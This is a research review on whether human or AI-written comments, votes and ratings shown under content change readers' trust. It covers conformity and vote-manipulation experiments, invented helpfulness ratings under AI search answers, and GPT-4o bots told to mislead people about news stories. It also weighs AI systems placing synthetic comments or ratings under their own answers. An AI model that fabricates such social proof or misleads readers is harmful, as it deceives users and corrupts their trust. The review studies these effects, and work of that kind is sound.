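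Lee and Nass think the voices worked by making students imagine several speakers. Their evidence is that the number of voices no longer predicted students' opinions of the books once they controlled for social presence. In the second experiment, its standardised coefficient fell from 0.31 to 0.03. But their social presence questionnaire asked how easily students could tell one reviewer from another, and how far they felt that two or more people had talked to them. Five voices would raise those scores almost by definition. The questionnaire also asked how much attention students had paid. One artificial voice reading fifteen reviews is monotonous, and students who heard five may have listened better. A memory test could have checked this, and Lee and Nass list the lack of one among the study's limitations.

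People who weigh evidence might respond the same way without imagining anybody. Each book's reviews came in a single recording, so when one voice read all five, some students may have lost track of where one reviewer stopped and the next began. Different voices would have made it clear that there were in fact five reviewers. The voices would mislead people only if one person or model had written all the reviews, and Lee and Nass warn that companies could use different voices to deceive consumers in this way.

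They also review older research on why several speakers are more persuasive than one. The advantage appears when the speakers give different, convincing arguments and the audience sees or hears them directly and thinks of them as independent. Four vaccine comments that merely repeat that the answer is right would not offer different arguments, and comments that openly come from one model would give readers little reason to think of them as independent. In 2002, Eun-Ju Lee and Nass took up the separate question of whether several computers can pressure a person as a human majority does.

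Five voices did not significantly raise the website's credibility scores in either experiment, though the scores were slightly higher in the first. If comments work similarly, they could improve readers' opinion of an answer without making them trust the service that gave it. Lee and Nass measured only attitudes, among college students in a single sitting, and they suggest that future studies give participants real money to see what they buy.

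### A failed replication

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands and describes the study as the experiment's first direct replication. The 132 participants were mostly women, with an average age of almost 23. Heyselaar used the original script, including the same tutoring, test and self-praise. Afterwards, 74 people rated the computer on the machine that had taught them, and 58 rated it on an identical one next door. As in the original, the computer had no face or voice, and its text referred to "this computer" rather than "I".

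The average rating was 5.7 in both groups, and the spread of answers was similar, at 2.2 on the teaching computer and 2.1 on the other. With this many participants, the result is hard to reconcile with a true difference of more than about 0.3 standard deviations in the predicted direction, a fifth of the effect in the original experiment. It does not rule out a smaller politeness effect.

Heyselaar suggests one way the original claim could still be true. People now assume that computers share data over the internet, so participants may have thought that the first computer had access to what they entered on the second, and been polite on both. The averages fit this explanation well, since both Dutch groups gave ratings close to the polite students' 5.6 in 1994 and well above the other group's 4.5. However, comparing raw scores across three decades and two countries is risky, and the Dutch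 participants may simply have had a higher opinion of the tutoring.

A paper questionnaire would have helped settle the matter, because nobody expects a computer to read a sheet of paper. The original experiment included a group that answered on paper. Heyselaar left this group out because ratings on paper and on screen might differ for reasons unrelated to politeness.

### Does the response depend on novelty?

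Heyselaar's own explanation is that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, and that the response fades as they get used to it. The students of the early 1990s used computers every day, but mainly for word processing and email. A computer that taught them and commented on its own performance was new to them, and people tend to rate new technology more favourably than familiar technology.

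Heyselaar supports this with studies that followed people over time. Children at first learned more from robot tutors than from traditional teaching, but the advantage had shrunk after three weeks. In another study, people talked repeatedly with a chatbot over three weeks, and their ratings of its intimacy, believability and likeability fell with each conversation. If novelty is the cause, social responses to today's chatbots should also fade, and Heyselaar suggests that applications that depend on those responses could stop working within a generation.

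The theory would also explain why earlier attempts to extend CASA had mixed results. The successes Heyselaar cites include a talking car navigation system in 2005, a lost robot that asked for help in 2016 and the voice assistant Alexa in 2020, all fairly new at the time. The failures include a text-based chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021, which Heyselaar classes as no longer novel.

This sorting is not very convincing, because a classification that researchers make after seeing the results can fit almost any pattern. Few people had talked to a chatbot in 2003, and it is hard to see why robots would be new in 2016 and familiar in 2021. Heyselaar's list of successes also includes two studies of smartphones from 2018 and 2019, when smartphones were already common. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, concluded that people are not polite to small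 computers, although these were then newer than desktops.

The failed replication doesn't favour novelty over other explanations. The original effect may have been much smaller than it looked, as often happens with samples of ten. People may have learned separate habits for dealing with machines, or politeness may differ between students in California and the Netherlands. A better test of novelty would measure how familiar each participant is with a technology, or bring the same people back over several months. The founding experiments each took place in a single session, which lasted about 50 minutes in the teammate study, so they couldn't have detected a response that wore off.

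This result also does not justify discarding every other CASA result. Heyselaar tested politeness, and points out that other findings need their own replications. Five voices could persuade people more than one even if people are no longer polite to desktop computers, particularly if the voices work by holding attention or by making the number of reviewers clear.

### Chatbots and language models

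Recent research on language models often starts from CASA without retesting the original findings. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites Heyselaar's result but still expects CASA to apply, because chatbots and language models are still emerging and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer could. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* uses CASA to explain why people might respond to the appearance and manner of an openly artificial source of health information.

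*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) describes people's social response to computers as firmly established by decades of research, citing 1990s studies of gender stereotypes and politeness alongside later work. However, the one direct replication of the politeness experiment failed.

The two reasons for expecting language models to be different lead to opposite predictions. If the response depends on novelty, it should already be weakening among the many heavy users. Gausen and colleagues note that the companion service Character.AI alone reports 20,000 queries a second. If the response depends on social cues, it should grow as models become more fluent and gain realistic voices. Comparing new and long-standing users of the same chatbot would help to separate the two explanations, as would giving experienced users a plainer or more human-sounding version of it.

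Voices may matter more now than they did in the founding experiments, where Reeves and Nass found that adding a voice made people no more polite. Gausen and colleagues report that synthetic speech gives a stronger impression of a person than text does, even when users know it is artificial. They also cite a 2025 study in which spoken AI responses persuaded people more than the same responses in writing. An AI system might therefore influence users more if it read its synthetic comments aloud in several voices than if it printed them. However, the speech in that study replied to the user, and comments from bystanders would not.

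A replication with chatbots should also include a human for comparison, which neither the 1994 experiment nor Heyselaar's did. People can be more polite to one computer than to another and still be far more polite to a person. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) examined what people wrote in conversation rather than their questionnaire answers, and found that they behaved differently when they thought their partner was a computer. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) presented an interviewer as either a human or a computer, and participants tried harder to please and defer to the supposed human. Even a successful repeat of the politeness experiment would therefore not show whether a synthetic comment carries as much weight as a human one.

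## Experiments with human audience reactions

Whether a synthetic comment works like a human one depends on how much human reactions change people's judgement. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, published in the 1950s. Each participant joined a group and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone almost never got this wrong. But the rest of the group were working for Asch, and on certain rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants agreed with them on about a third of these rounds, and about three-quarters of participants did so at least once.

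Asch's participants had to answer in front of the group, but someone reading about vaccines on a phone does not. When Asch let participants write their answers privately, they conformed much less, so a large part of the original effect was probably normative influence. They also conformed less when one other member of the group gave the right answer. The doubtful comment under the vaccine answer might similarly help a sceptical reader by showing that they aren't alone. But Asch's participants could see the lines for themselves, while few readers can check a tetanus schedule so easily, so readers have more reason to rely on other people. Asch's figures could therefore be too high or too low for comments on a web page.

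### Laughter and the debate line

Radio and television producers began adding recorded laughter to comedies because weaker programmes didn't get long laughs from real audiences, according to Neuroscience News' *Canned laughter works and makes ‘dad jokes’ funny*. Cai and colleagues (2019) tested the practice in *Modulation of humor ratings of bad jokes by other people's laughter*. They recorded 40 deliberately bad jokes and followed them with either posed or spontaneous laughter. According to Inverse, 48 neurotypical and 24 autistic adults rated the jokes. Both kinds of laughter made the jokes seem funnier to both groups, and spontaneous laughter had the larger effect.

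Reports of the effect's size differ. The Loh Down on Science's *Chuckle Tracks* gives an increase of 5 percent for posed laughter and 13 percent for spontaneous laughter, while Smithsonian Magazine gives about 10 percent and 15 to 20 percent. A later paper from the same research group, *Mapping the differential impact of spontaneous and conversational laughter*, suggests that spontaneous laughter works better because it is more authentic. A more recent study, *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies* (Mitschke, Ziereis and colleagues, 2025), also supports the basic effect. In it, 41 people listened to jokes while trying to control their amusement. Hearing another person laugh made their amusement harder to control and the jokes seem funnier.

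If text works similarly, stock praise should have less effect than a comment that sounds sincere. However, other people's laughter can reasonably be part of what makes a joke enjoyable, whereas a fact such as the correct interval between tetanus boosters doesn't depend on how anyone feels.

*Social Influence in Televised Election Debates* (Davis, Bowers and Memon, 2011) reports an experiment on a more serious judgement, that of viewers watching a British election debate. Some broadcasters show a moving line, known as the worm, that tracks how a small panel of undecided voters is responding to the speakers. On the night of the last debate of the 2010 campaign, 150 students watched the live broadcast in two lecture theatres, believing they were in a memory study. Davis moved a fake worm from his office by pressing keys, and a program biased it towards Gordon Brown in one theatre and Nick Clegg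 in the other.

Among students who saw a line favouring Brown, 47 percent said he had won and 35 percent said Clegg had. Among those who saw a line favouring Clegg, 9 percent said Brown had won and 79 percent said Clegg had. The line also affected which leader students wanted as prime minister, including students who already had a preference. Its bias predicted the verdicts even of students who said they disagreed with the line. Only 13 percent were sure that the researchers had manipulated it, and the results followed the same pattern among students who suspected nothing.

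These differences are very large, but there are reasons to treat them with caution. Who "won" a debate depends partly on how the audience received it, and a measure of audience response is good evidence of that. The difference in preferred prime minister is harder to explain this way. A more serious problem is that each version of the line appeared in only one room, so if students in one theatre groaned at Brown, everybody who saw that version heard it. The statistical tests treat the students as 150 separate cases, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Davis and colleagues also had to tell the students about the deception immediately afterwards, so they could not find out whether the effect would have lasted until election day.

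The line can also affect ratings in only one direction. In an earlier experiment that Davis and colleagues describe, participants watched clips from the German version of *Pop Idol*, a televised singing contest, with a positive, neutral or negative audience line. The negative line lowered their ratings of the performance, but the positive line didn't raise them compared with the neutral one.

### Votes and download counts

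A vote can influence other people even though it gives less information than a comment and contains no reasons. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly added upvotes and downvotes to comments on a social news website. An artificial upvote made later users 32 percent more likely to give a positive rating and raised the comment's final score by 25 percent on average. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect on average. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that some users followed the negative vote while others corrected it, and the two responses cancelled out.

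The upvote could have raised a comment's score by changing people's opinions or by attracting people who would have approved of the comment anyway. The researchers could examine this because they observed the same users many times. They found that the added votes increased voting in general, with little sign that they attracted a particular type of voter. Within some groups of users, the added votes also changed the proportion of positive votes. Taylor concludes that changed opinions were at least part of the effect. The 25 percent figure therefore reflects both changed opinions and higher turnout, on a site where people already tended to upvote.

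Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger later ran a similar experiment on Reddit. Every two minutes for five months, their program picked the most recent post and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, according to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*. Downvotes lowered final scores, unlike in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues. Votes also help determine which posts people see on Reddit, so part of the effect may come from the site's ranking rather than from readers' opinions.

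In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 participants download songs they had not heard before. Only some participants could see how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. Stronger social influence widened the gap between hits and failures and made hits harder to predict. A song's quality only partly determined its success, although the best songs rarely did badly.

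Those counts were real, but in a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the ranking so that unpopular songs appeared popular (*Leading the Herd Astray*). For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, which suggests that an audience has less influence when people can judge for themselves. Readers can't test a vaccine schedule the way they can listen to a song and decide whether they like it, so false popularity might last longer for that kind of information. But download counts may work mainly by influencing which of many songs people try, and someone who already has an answer in front of them doesn't face that choice.

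### Comments under posts and advertisements

Written comments are closer to the vaccine example, and the largest experiment on them used real comments. For *Social Media Comments*, Donati and Song (2026) worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, and first advertised its posts to about 131,000 Facebook users to collect natural reactions. Most emoji reactions were supportive, but most comments were hostile. Men were more than three times as likely as women to comment. The comments gave a badly distorted picture of the audience, so human comments are not unbiased evidence of public opinion either.

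The researchers then showed posts on environmental justice to 1,054,015 other users. Each post had no visible comments, two supportive ones, two opposing ones, or one of each. An automated system hid any new comments to keep these combinations unchanged. Opposing comments raised the share of people who clicked through to the organisation's website from 0.228 to about 0.262 percent, while supportive comments made no detectable difference. These small averages cover everyone who received the post, but few users opened the comment section, which they had to do to read the comments.

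More clicks did not mean more support for the organisation. In a separate survey experiment, 3,868 Americans saw three posts, again with no comments, two supportive comments or two opposing comments. Both kinds of comment made people look at the posts for longer. But opposing comments reduced agreement with the organisation by about 0.13 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. The share of people who pledged part of a possible lottery prize to the organisation was 73 percent without comments and 5.5 percentage points lower with opposing comments. Supportive comments had no significant effect on attitudes or donations.

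This is the best available estimate of how much a couple of human comments change attitudes, and it is much smaller than the differences in the debate experiment. It covers only the immediate effect, on a subject about which most Americans already have opinions. The comments contained arguments and also showed what other people thought, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The arguments may help explain the difference between supportive and opposing comments, since a supportive comment often repeats the post, while an opposing one can raise an objection the reader had not considered.

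The pattern is almost the reverse of what Muchnik and colleagues found for votes. This may be because users can cancel an unfair downvote by voting the other way, while survey participants cannot counter a hostile comment. On Facebook, where people could respond, opposing comments did attract extra supportive reactions and replies. The pattern suggests that the one doubtful comment on the vaccine answer could matter more than the four favourable ones, at least if it gives a reason that the reader finds plausible.

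Park and De Freitas (2026), in *Automated Comment Moderation Enhances Social Media Advertising Performance*, studied what happens when a company removes hostile comments from beneath its advertisements. In one field test, a money transfer company used a service that automatically hid harmful comments and replied to some of the others. The share of clicks on the advertisement that led to a completed registration rose from 1.67 percent in the five months before the service began to 1.94 percent in the five months after. The company's reputation or the time of year could also have contributed to the rise.

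A second field test avoided this problem by running matched advertisements for an online education company at the same time, with and without the service. The managed advertisements led to 22 purchases and the others to 15. With so few purchases, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Both tests combined hiding comments with replying to them, so they also can't show which of the two helped.

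The online experiments are more informative. Participants, nearly all of them American women, saw an advertisement for a hair dryer from an invented brand. Two favourable comments appeared below it, and some participants also saw two abusive attacks on the brand. On a 100-point scale, the average stated likelihood of clicking "Shop now" was 36.9 with the attacks and 47.2 without them. When the experiment was repeated with 2,485 people, the averages were 34.1 and 46.9. Replies from the brand to the favourable comments made no detectable difference. Every participant saw the favourable comments, so the experiments don't show whether those comments helped.

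In another experiment, with 800 people, some participants also saw a section where the platform listed any replies the brand had hidden. The table gives average scores on 100-point scales.

| What happened to the attacks | Hidden replies not shown: purchase intention | Hidden replies not shown: trust in brand | Hidden replies shown: purchase intention | Hidden replies shown: trust in brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
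| The brand left them in place | 40.6 | 44.9 | 45.2 | 52.3 |
| The brand hid them | 52.6 | 53.7 | 37.5 | 41.1 |

Hiding the attacks helped the brand only while people didn't know about it. Once the platform revealed the attacks, participants had read them whether or not the brand had hidden them, so the lower scores in the bottom row reflect the hiding itself. Park and De Freitas found no such reversal when the brand itself disclosed its moderation policy, but brands that do this don't normally show people which comments they have removed.

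The results suggest that readers consider how a set of comments came about when something draws their attention to it. A company that writes its own favourable comments interferes more than one that hides abuse, so readers might react at least as strongly if they found out. People who saw the attacks were more favourable to the brand when the platform confirmed that it had hidden nothing, so criticism may do less damage when readers know that the comments are complete.

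### Audiences that did not exist

Experimenters fabricated many of these reactions. Asch's groups were following instructions, the line shown in the lecture theatres didn't come from undecided voters, and Muchnik and colleagues assigned votes at random. Salganik and Watts reversed a real ranking. None of these signals reflected what an audience thought, yet they influenced people who had no reason to doubt them. An audience that doesn't exist can therefore have an effect if people believe in it or at least don't question it.

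Synthetic comments should therefore be able to produce similar effects if they pass for human ones just as convincingly. We can't predict the effect of openly artificial comments from these experiments, because nobody told the participants until afterwards that the audience was invented. Recorded laughter might be a partial exception, since many listeners know that producers add it, but the laughter in the experiment by Cai and colleagues still came from people.

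### One opinion repeated and one source copied

Comments can also mislead by making an opinion seem more widespread than it is. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the popularity of an opinion from its familiarity*, found that participants thought an opinion was more widespread in a group after hearing one member express it several times than after hearing it once, even when they knew the same person was speaking each time. The researchers' explanation is that repetition makes an opinion come to mind more easily, and people mistake this familiarity for popularity.

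Readers could understand a label stating that one model wrote all five vaccine comments and still get the impression that many people accept the answer. However, the experiments measured people's estimates of how common an opinion was, which is different from whether they agreed with it.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, measured confidence in the claim itself. Participants read several reports that reached the same conclusion, relying either on different primary sources or all on the same one. They were about equally confident in the conclusion either way. They made this error even immediately after saying that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

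In a study of AI agents, *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) treats three publishers that repeat one assertion as a single root of evidence. The participants did not reason this way, which counts against the theory that readers simply weigh comments as evidence, at least when they must work out for themselves that the sources overlap.

Later work suggests that this error is easier to correct than it first appeared. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, argued that participants may have been unsure whether the different primary sources were independent. A reader who suspects that four experts used the same data has good reason not to count them as four independent sources. When the researchers made it clear that the data were independent, participants placed more confidence in real consensus than in repetition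 of one source.

How a page describes its commenters could therefore matter as much as whether it describes them at all. Readers can't tell from a general "AI-generated" label whether the five comments are independent, but they could from a notice that one model wrote all five from a single judgement.

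## Experiments with reactions that readers take to be human

In a few experiments, participants saw machine-generated reactions that they had reason to think came from people. Li and Aral's experiment came closest to the vaccine example, because its participants knew that an AI system had written the answers. But the reactions it showed them were only percentages. Researchers who used full AI-written comments put them under news stories rather than AI answers.

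### An invented rating under an AI answer

Li and Aral entered nine questions into Google in January 2024 and saved its AI answers. Five were about policy disputes, such as whether more gun control would increase or reduce crime. The rest were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and climate change. Two months later, the researchers randomly divided participants into six groups. One group saw plain AI answers and another saw the same text as an ordinary search result. The other four saw AI answers with reference links, coloured highlighting of uncertain statements, an explanation of AI search, or feedback from other users.

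For the 857 people in the feedback group, each answer ended with the sentence "X% of users found generative information relevant to the topic helpful", with the actual topic and an invented number filled in. The percentage referred to AI information about the topic, not to the answer on the screen. Li and Aral chose this wording because an AI system writes a new response each time, so ratings of one exact answer would be unrealistic. A careful reader had reason to give the percentage less weight than a rating of the answer itself.

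Each participant saw high percentages under some answers and low ones under others. Compared with high percentages, low ones reduced trust by 0.21 points on the seven-point scale and willingness to share by 0.29 points. Each difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation, estimated from the spread of ratings in another group. That is close to the effect of two hostile human comments in Donati and Song's survey experiment.

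The vaccine answer was partly wrong. It recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited gave a much wider age range. The invented percentage affected trust in this answer anyway.

The percentage significantly affected trust on every question except immigration and universal healthcare, and willingness to share on every question except immigration, vaccines and civilian oversight of the police. Firm prior opinions may explain the two exceptions for trust, which are both policy disputes, but the evidence for this is weak because the percentage did affect trust on gun control, police oversight and taxes. Li and Aral's formal test for differences between topics compared feedback of any kind with no feedback, so it doesn't show whether the percentage's effect varied by topic.

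Two features of the design could have changed the size of the effect. A 20 percent rating probably looks worse to someone who has just seen an 85 percent rating, and a company that always showed high ratings would not create this contrast. The researchers also told participants at the start that they might see fictitious information, so some may have doubted the percentages, which would have weakened the effect.

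### Whether favourable feedback helps

Li and Aral state in their abstract that positive feedback increases trust and negative feedback reduces it. The main text supports a narrower claim because it compares the two kinds of feedback only with each other. The low percentages could account for the entire difference in trust, as hostile comments did on Facebook.

The supplementary tables give a partial answer. Trust in the feedback group as a whole was only 0.018 points higher than in the group that saw plain AI answers, and willingness to share only 0.022 points higher. Neither difference was significant, so the effects of high and low percentages must have roughly cancelled out. If half the percentages were high, the effects on trust compared with no feedback were approximately:

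$$\text{high: } 0.018 + \frac{0.213}{2} \approx 0.12 \qquad\qquad \text{low: } 0.018 - \frac{0.213}{2} \approx -0.09$$

These estimates are less certain than the published standard errors for comparisons between groups suggest, because those errors are calculated as if each person's nine ratings came from nine different people. Li and Aral's check, which reshuffled the group assignments, implies errors about twice as large. With errors of that size, the benefit of a high percentage could be from about 0.04 to 0.21 points. Favourable feedback therefore probably helped a little, but Li and Aral did not test this directly.

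A benefit of 0.12 points would be similar to the benefit of reference links, which raised trust by 0.09 points. Participants trusted answers with links about equally whether all the links were good or one was broken or irrelevant. They could have found a bad link by clicking it, but they had no way to check a percentage.

People who use real audience reactions describe a similar benefit. *Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI* (2026) studied a programming chatbot that showed posts from a human community alongside its answers. Users reported that the posts' authors, ratings and comment counts helped them trust the chatbot. One explained, "More comments means more people review this article." Synthetic comments would mislead readers who make this inference, because no people wrote them. However, these users were reporting what influenced them, and people often misjudge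 that.

### Clicks and the AI label

Li and Aral's feedback group made 0.43 fewer clicks per page than the group with plain AI answers. Neither group had reference links to click, so this difference doesn't show that people stop checking an answer once they know what others think of it. On each page, participants had to rate six statements and averaged about eight and a half clicks, so most clicks probably came from filling in the form.

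The groups with ordinary search results, highlighting or explanations also made 0.41 to 0.57 fewer clicks per page than the plain AI group, so the plain AI group may have clicked unusually often. Within the feedback group, whether the percentage was high or low made no significant difference to clicks or time on the page. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that audience reactions change what readers do.

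The AI label had a smaller effect on trust than the percentages did. With the label, the same text scored 0.04 points lower on trust, which was not a reliable difference, and 0.14 points lower on willingness to share. The layout also changed with the label, so the label may not explain the difference in sharing. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no significant effect of an AI label on attitudes, judged accuracy or sharing intentions among 1,601 Americans who read policy messages.

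If these estimates are right, a high percentage would more than offset any loss of trust from the AI label. But the balance may have changed since 2024, when about a third of Li and Aral's participants had never used an AI search engine. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared identical American queries across years and found that the share returning an AI answer rose from 42 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in 2025. People who see AI answers every day may rely less on what other users supposedly think of those answers.

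### Misleading comments from GPT-4o

*Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences* (Lu, Lim and Yin, 2025) tested full comments. The researchers told 176 Americans that they would review political news stories with other workers from the same recruitment site. Each participant chose a username and an avatar, read stories with comments underneath, and judged whether each story was real or fake. Seventeen of the 30 stories in the pool were real. In a pilot study, people judging alone were right only 50 to 70 percent of the time on most of the stories.

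The control group saw three comments that people had written during the pilot. A second group saw the same kind of human comments plus three from bots running on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. A third group saw three human comments, each with a bot's reply. The researchers instructed the bots to contradict the truth, so if a person had pointed out that a story was fake, the bot would reply that it was real.

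Bot comments lowered participants' accuracy by 0.24 standard deviations and bot replies lowered it by 0.26, which is about 12 percentage points for real-or-fake judgements. Participants could earn a small bonus for accuracy, so they had some reason to resist bad advice.

Lu and colleagues also measured discernment, which is the share of real stories a participant called real minus the share of fake stories they called real. Discernment fell by 0.61 standard deviations with bot comments and 0.73 with bot replies. These figures look much larger than the accuracy figures mainly because they compare participants' overall scores, which average out the noise in single judgements.

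The bots harmed sharing by casting doubt on real news. Participants' willingness to share real stories fell by 0.44 standard deviations with bot comments and 0.19 with bot replies, while their willingness to share fake ones did not change significantly. People who already don't intend to share a story can hardly become less willing, which may be why doubt had more effect than false reassurance. The result also fits the finding that opposing comments have more influence than supportive ones.

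Readers who think carefully could also produce these results. Suppose a reader is 60 percent sure of the right verdict, then sees three comments that contradict it from people who seem to have judged separately and are each right 60 percent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the reader should now be only 31 percent sure. Accuracy across a group differs from one person's confidence, but a fall of only 12 points suggests that participants did not fully trust the bots.

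The bots had a clear effect only when a story's political leaning conflicted with the participant's own. In those cases, the bots often gave people a reason to believe what suited them, for example that a true story flattering the other party was fake. Participants who did better on a test of analytical thinking were more accurate overall but no more resistant to the bots. This is weak evidence against the idea that analytical people are less open to social influence from machines, and 176 participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

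The experiment also can't show whether it mattered that a machine wrote the misleading messages. The control group saw three messages per story and the other groups saw six, so the groups differed in the amount of commentary as well as its accuracy. More importantly, no group saw misleading comments written by people. Three such comments might have done as much harm as the bots' comments, or more. A fair comparison would give every group the same number of comments making the same false claims, and vary only who wrote them.

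Some participants in these experiments may not have taken the bots for people. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), a bot with accurate views joined networks of human participants. Afterwards, 51 percent of the people in those networks reported having interacted with a bot, compared with 22 percent in the control group. The bot still influenced beliefs, so some suspicion does not necessarily remove the effect.

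### Likes compared with an AI verdict

Counts of likes seem to influence readers much less than comments or helpfulness ratings do. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines. Each headline appeared with a randomly assigned number of likes, shares and comments, which was zero, low, medium or high. These numbers had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or willingness to share, even with more than 21,000 ratings in the analysis.

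Participants also saw one of three kinds of credibility signal, or none. The signals were a verdict from ChatGPT, such as "accurate" or "unverified", ratings from GroundNews, a service that classifies news coverage by political leaning, and the same GroundNews ratings reversed. Participants' accuracy ratings followed ChatGPT's verdicts, which accounted for roughly a third of the variation.

That figure exaggerates ChatGPT's influence, because ChatGPT didn't assign its verdicts at random and a headline it called inaccurate may have looked doubtful to people anyway. A fairer comparison is with participants who saw no verdict. Hoq and colleagues report that ratings moved in the direction of the verdict there too, but they don't show those results in full. On average, the GroundNews ratings raised perceived accuracy slightly more than ChatGPT did, despite the paper's title. ChatGPT raised willingness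 to share the most, and its effect varied less with people's politics.

The weak effect of likes seems to conflict with Li and Aral's results, and with the experiments in which a single artificial upvote changed later ratings. Hoq and colleagues suggest that likes may have little influence outside a familiar platform. The numbers may also have meant different things. A helpfulness rating of 20 percent implies that most users were dissatisfied, whereas a headline with few likes may just be new. False and infuriating headlines also attract likes, shares and comments, so a large number of these reactions is poor evidence that a headline is accurate.

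An experiment by Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) supports this explanation. They showed 144 participants simulated discussion threads, some of which showed the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. Seeing the percentages made participants conform more to the majority than reading the comments alone did. Synthetic comments might therefore have more influence if the page also summarized them with a figure such as "80 percent agree".

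ChatGPT's verdict was a single opinion and openly artificial, so it was not an audience reaction. Its influence still matters to anyone deciding what to place under an AI answer, because a labelled check by a second AI system might persuade readers more than a large count of invented likes. A company could also use such a check without deceiving anyone.

### Peers who agree with the AI

Readers who think people wrote the comments under an AI answer may still wonder whether the commenters simply believed the AI. *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. In three experiments, participants judged whether health headlines were true after seeing the judgements of earlier participants and of an "expert", whose judgement the researchers had inserted. Some participants also saw an AI system's verdict, which the earlier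 participants in their group had seen too.

An accurate AI verdict helped people tell true headlines from false ones even when they could also see the opinions of peers and an expert. The benefit was larger when the AI's verdict differed from the expert's, and it remained when the researchers described the expert's credentials as verified. In exploratory analyses, the AI had more influence than the expert. But participants couldn't tell when the AI was wrong, so its mistakes misled them.

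Part of the AI's influence came through the peers, who had adopted its verdict and passed it on. Participants seem to have allowed for this, because they gave their peers slightly less weight when most of those peers agreed with the AI. The inference account predicts this, since peers who copy the AI add no independent evidence. In the experiments by Yousif and colleagues, by contrast, people made no allowance for a shared source. Participants may have found it easier to suspect copying here because the AI's verdict was displayed next to the peers' judgements.

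The same suspicion could weaken synthetic comments that pass for human. Unlike "Great answer, very clear", the comment "Same as my pharmacist told me" at least suggests a source other than the AI. If readers discount people who merely agree with an AI, the pharmacist comment should have more influence, even though the pharmacist is invented. However, the discount was small and was found in an unplanned analysis.

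### AI summaries of customer reviews

Online shops already display AI-written summaries of what customers think. A review summary on Amazon begins "Customers say" and ends with a note that it was generated from customer reviews. Readers can know that a machine wrote the summary and still believe the opinions in it are human.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested how much such summaries influence shoppers. They asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product after reading its description, then again after an AI summary and after four customer reviews, which appeared in random order. The researchers took real Amazon summaries and reversed the judgements by hand to create positive and negative versions about the same features. For example, the camera's autofocus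 was fast in one version and slow in the other.

The summaries moved people's attitudes in the expected direction by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The table shows the shift in each case for a participant with an average prior rating, as estimated from the researchers' statistical model.

| AI summary | Movement when shown before the reviews | Movement when shown after the reviews |
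|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |

A negative summary shown first had about five times as much influence as a positive one shown first. Part of the gap could be a ceiling effect, since a positive summary had little room to improve people's impression of the product if the description had already made a good one. Still, invented criticism from an AI strongly influenced people, much as hostile human comments did in the advertising experiments.

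Customer reviews had about the same influence whether participants read them before or after the AI summary. When the two disagreed, the reviews had more effect. Participants kept their attitude in 46 percent of cases after reading a conflicting AI summary, but in only 23 percent after reading conflicting reviews. The reviews included personal stories and specific complaints, such as a photographer's account of a shutter that jammed in the middle of a shoot, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human versus machine authorship.

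Participants consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summaries had influenced them more. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much AI summaries affect them.

A smaller experiment found a stronger effect from summaries. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, 70 people read either product reviews or chatbots' summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases after reading a summary and in 52 percent after reading the original reviews. In the same project, chatbots changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5 percent of cases. The summaries may therefore have persuaded people because they were more favourable than the reviews, rather than because of their authorship or length.

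On the vaccine page, the comments appear below the answer, so readers would normally read the answer first. The shopping results suggest that this order would reduce the influence of text that readers recognise as an AI's account of other people's views. Comments that readers take to be individual patients' experiences might keep more of their influence, as the customer reviews did.

### The missing combination

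None of these experiments placed AI-written comments that readers took to be human under an answer that they knew came from an AI.

| Work | Reaction | Who seemed to hold the opinion | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | Invented helpfulness percentage | Other users | AI answers |
| Lu and colleagues | Comments and replies from GPT-4o | Other participants | News stories |
| Hoq and colleagues | Invented numbers of likes, shares and comments | Social media users | News headlines |
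| Wang and colleagues | AI summaries edited by the researchers | Customers | Products |
| No experiment yet | AI-written comments | Other users | AI answers |

Combining the existing results would not fill the gap. Li and Aral's percentages contained no arguments or personal experiences. The GPT-4o bots attacked true stories and defended false ones, and no group saw only accurate comments. Readers of an AI answer may also be quicker than other readers to suspect that the comments are artificial.

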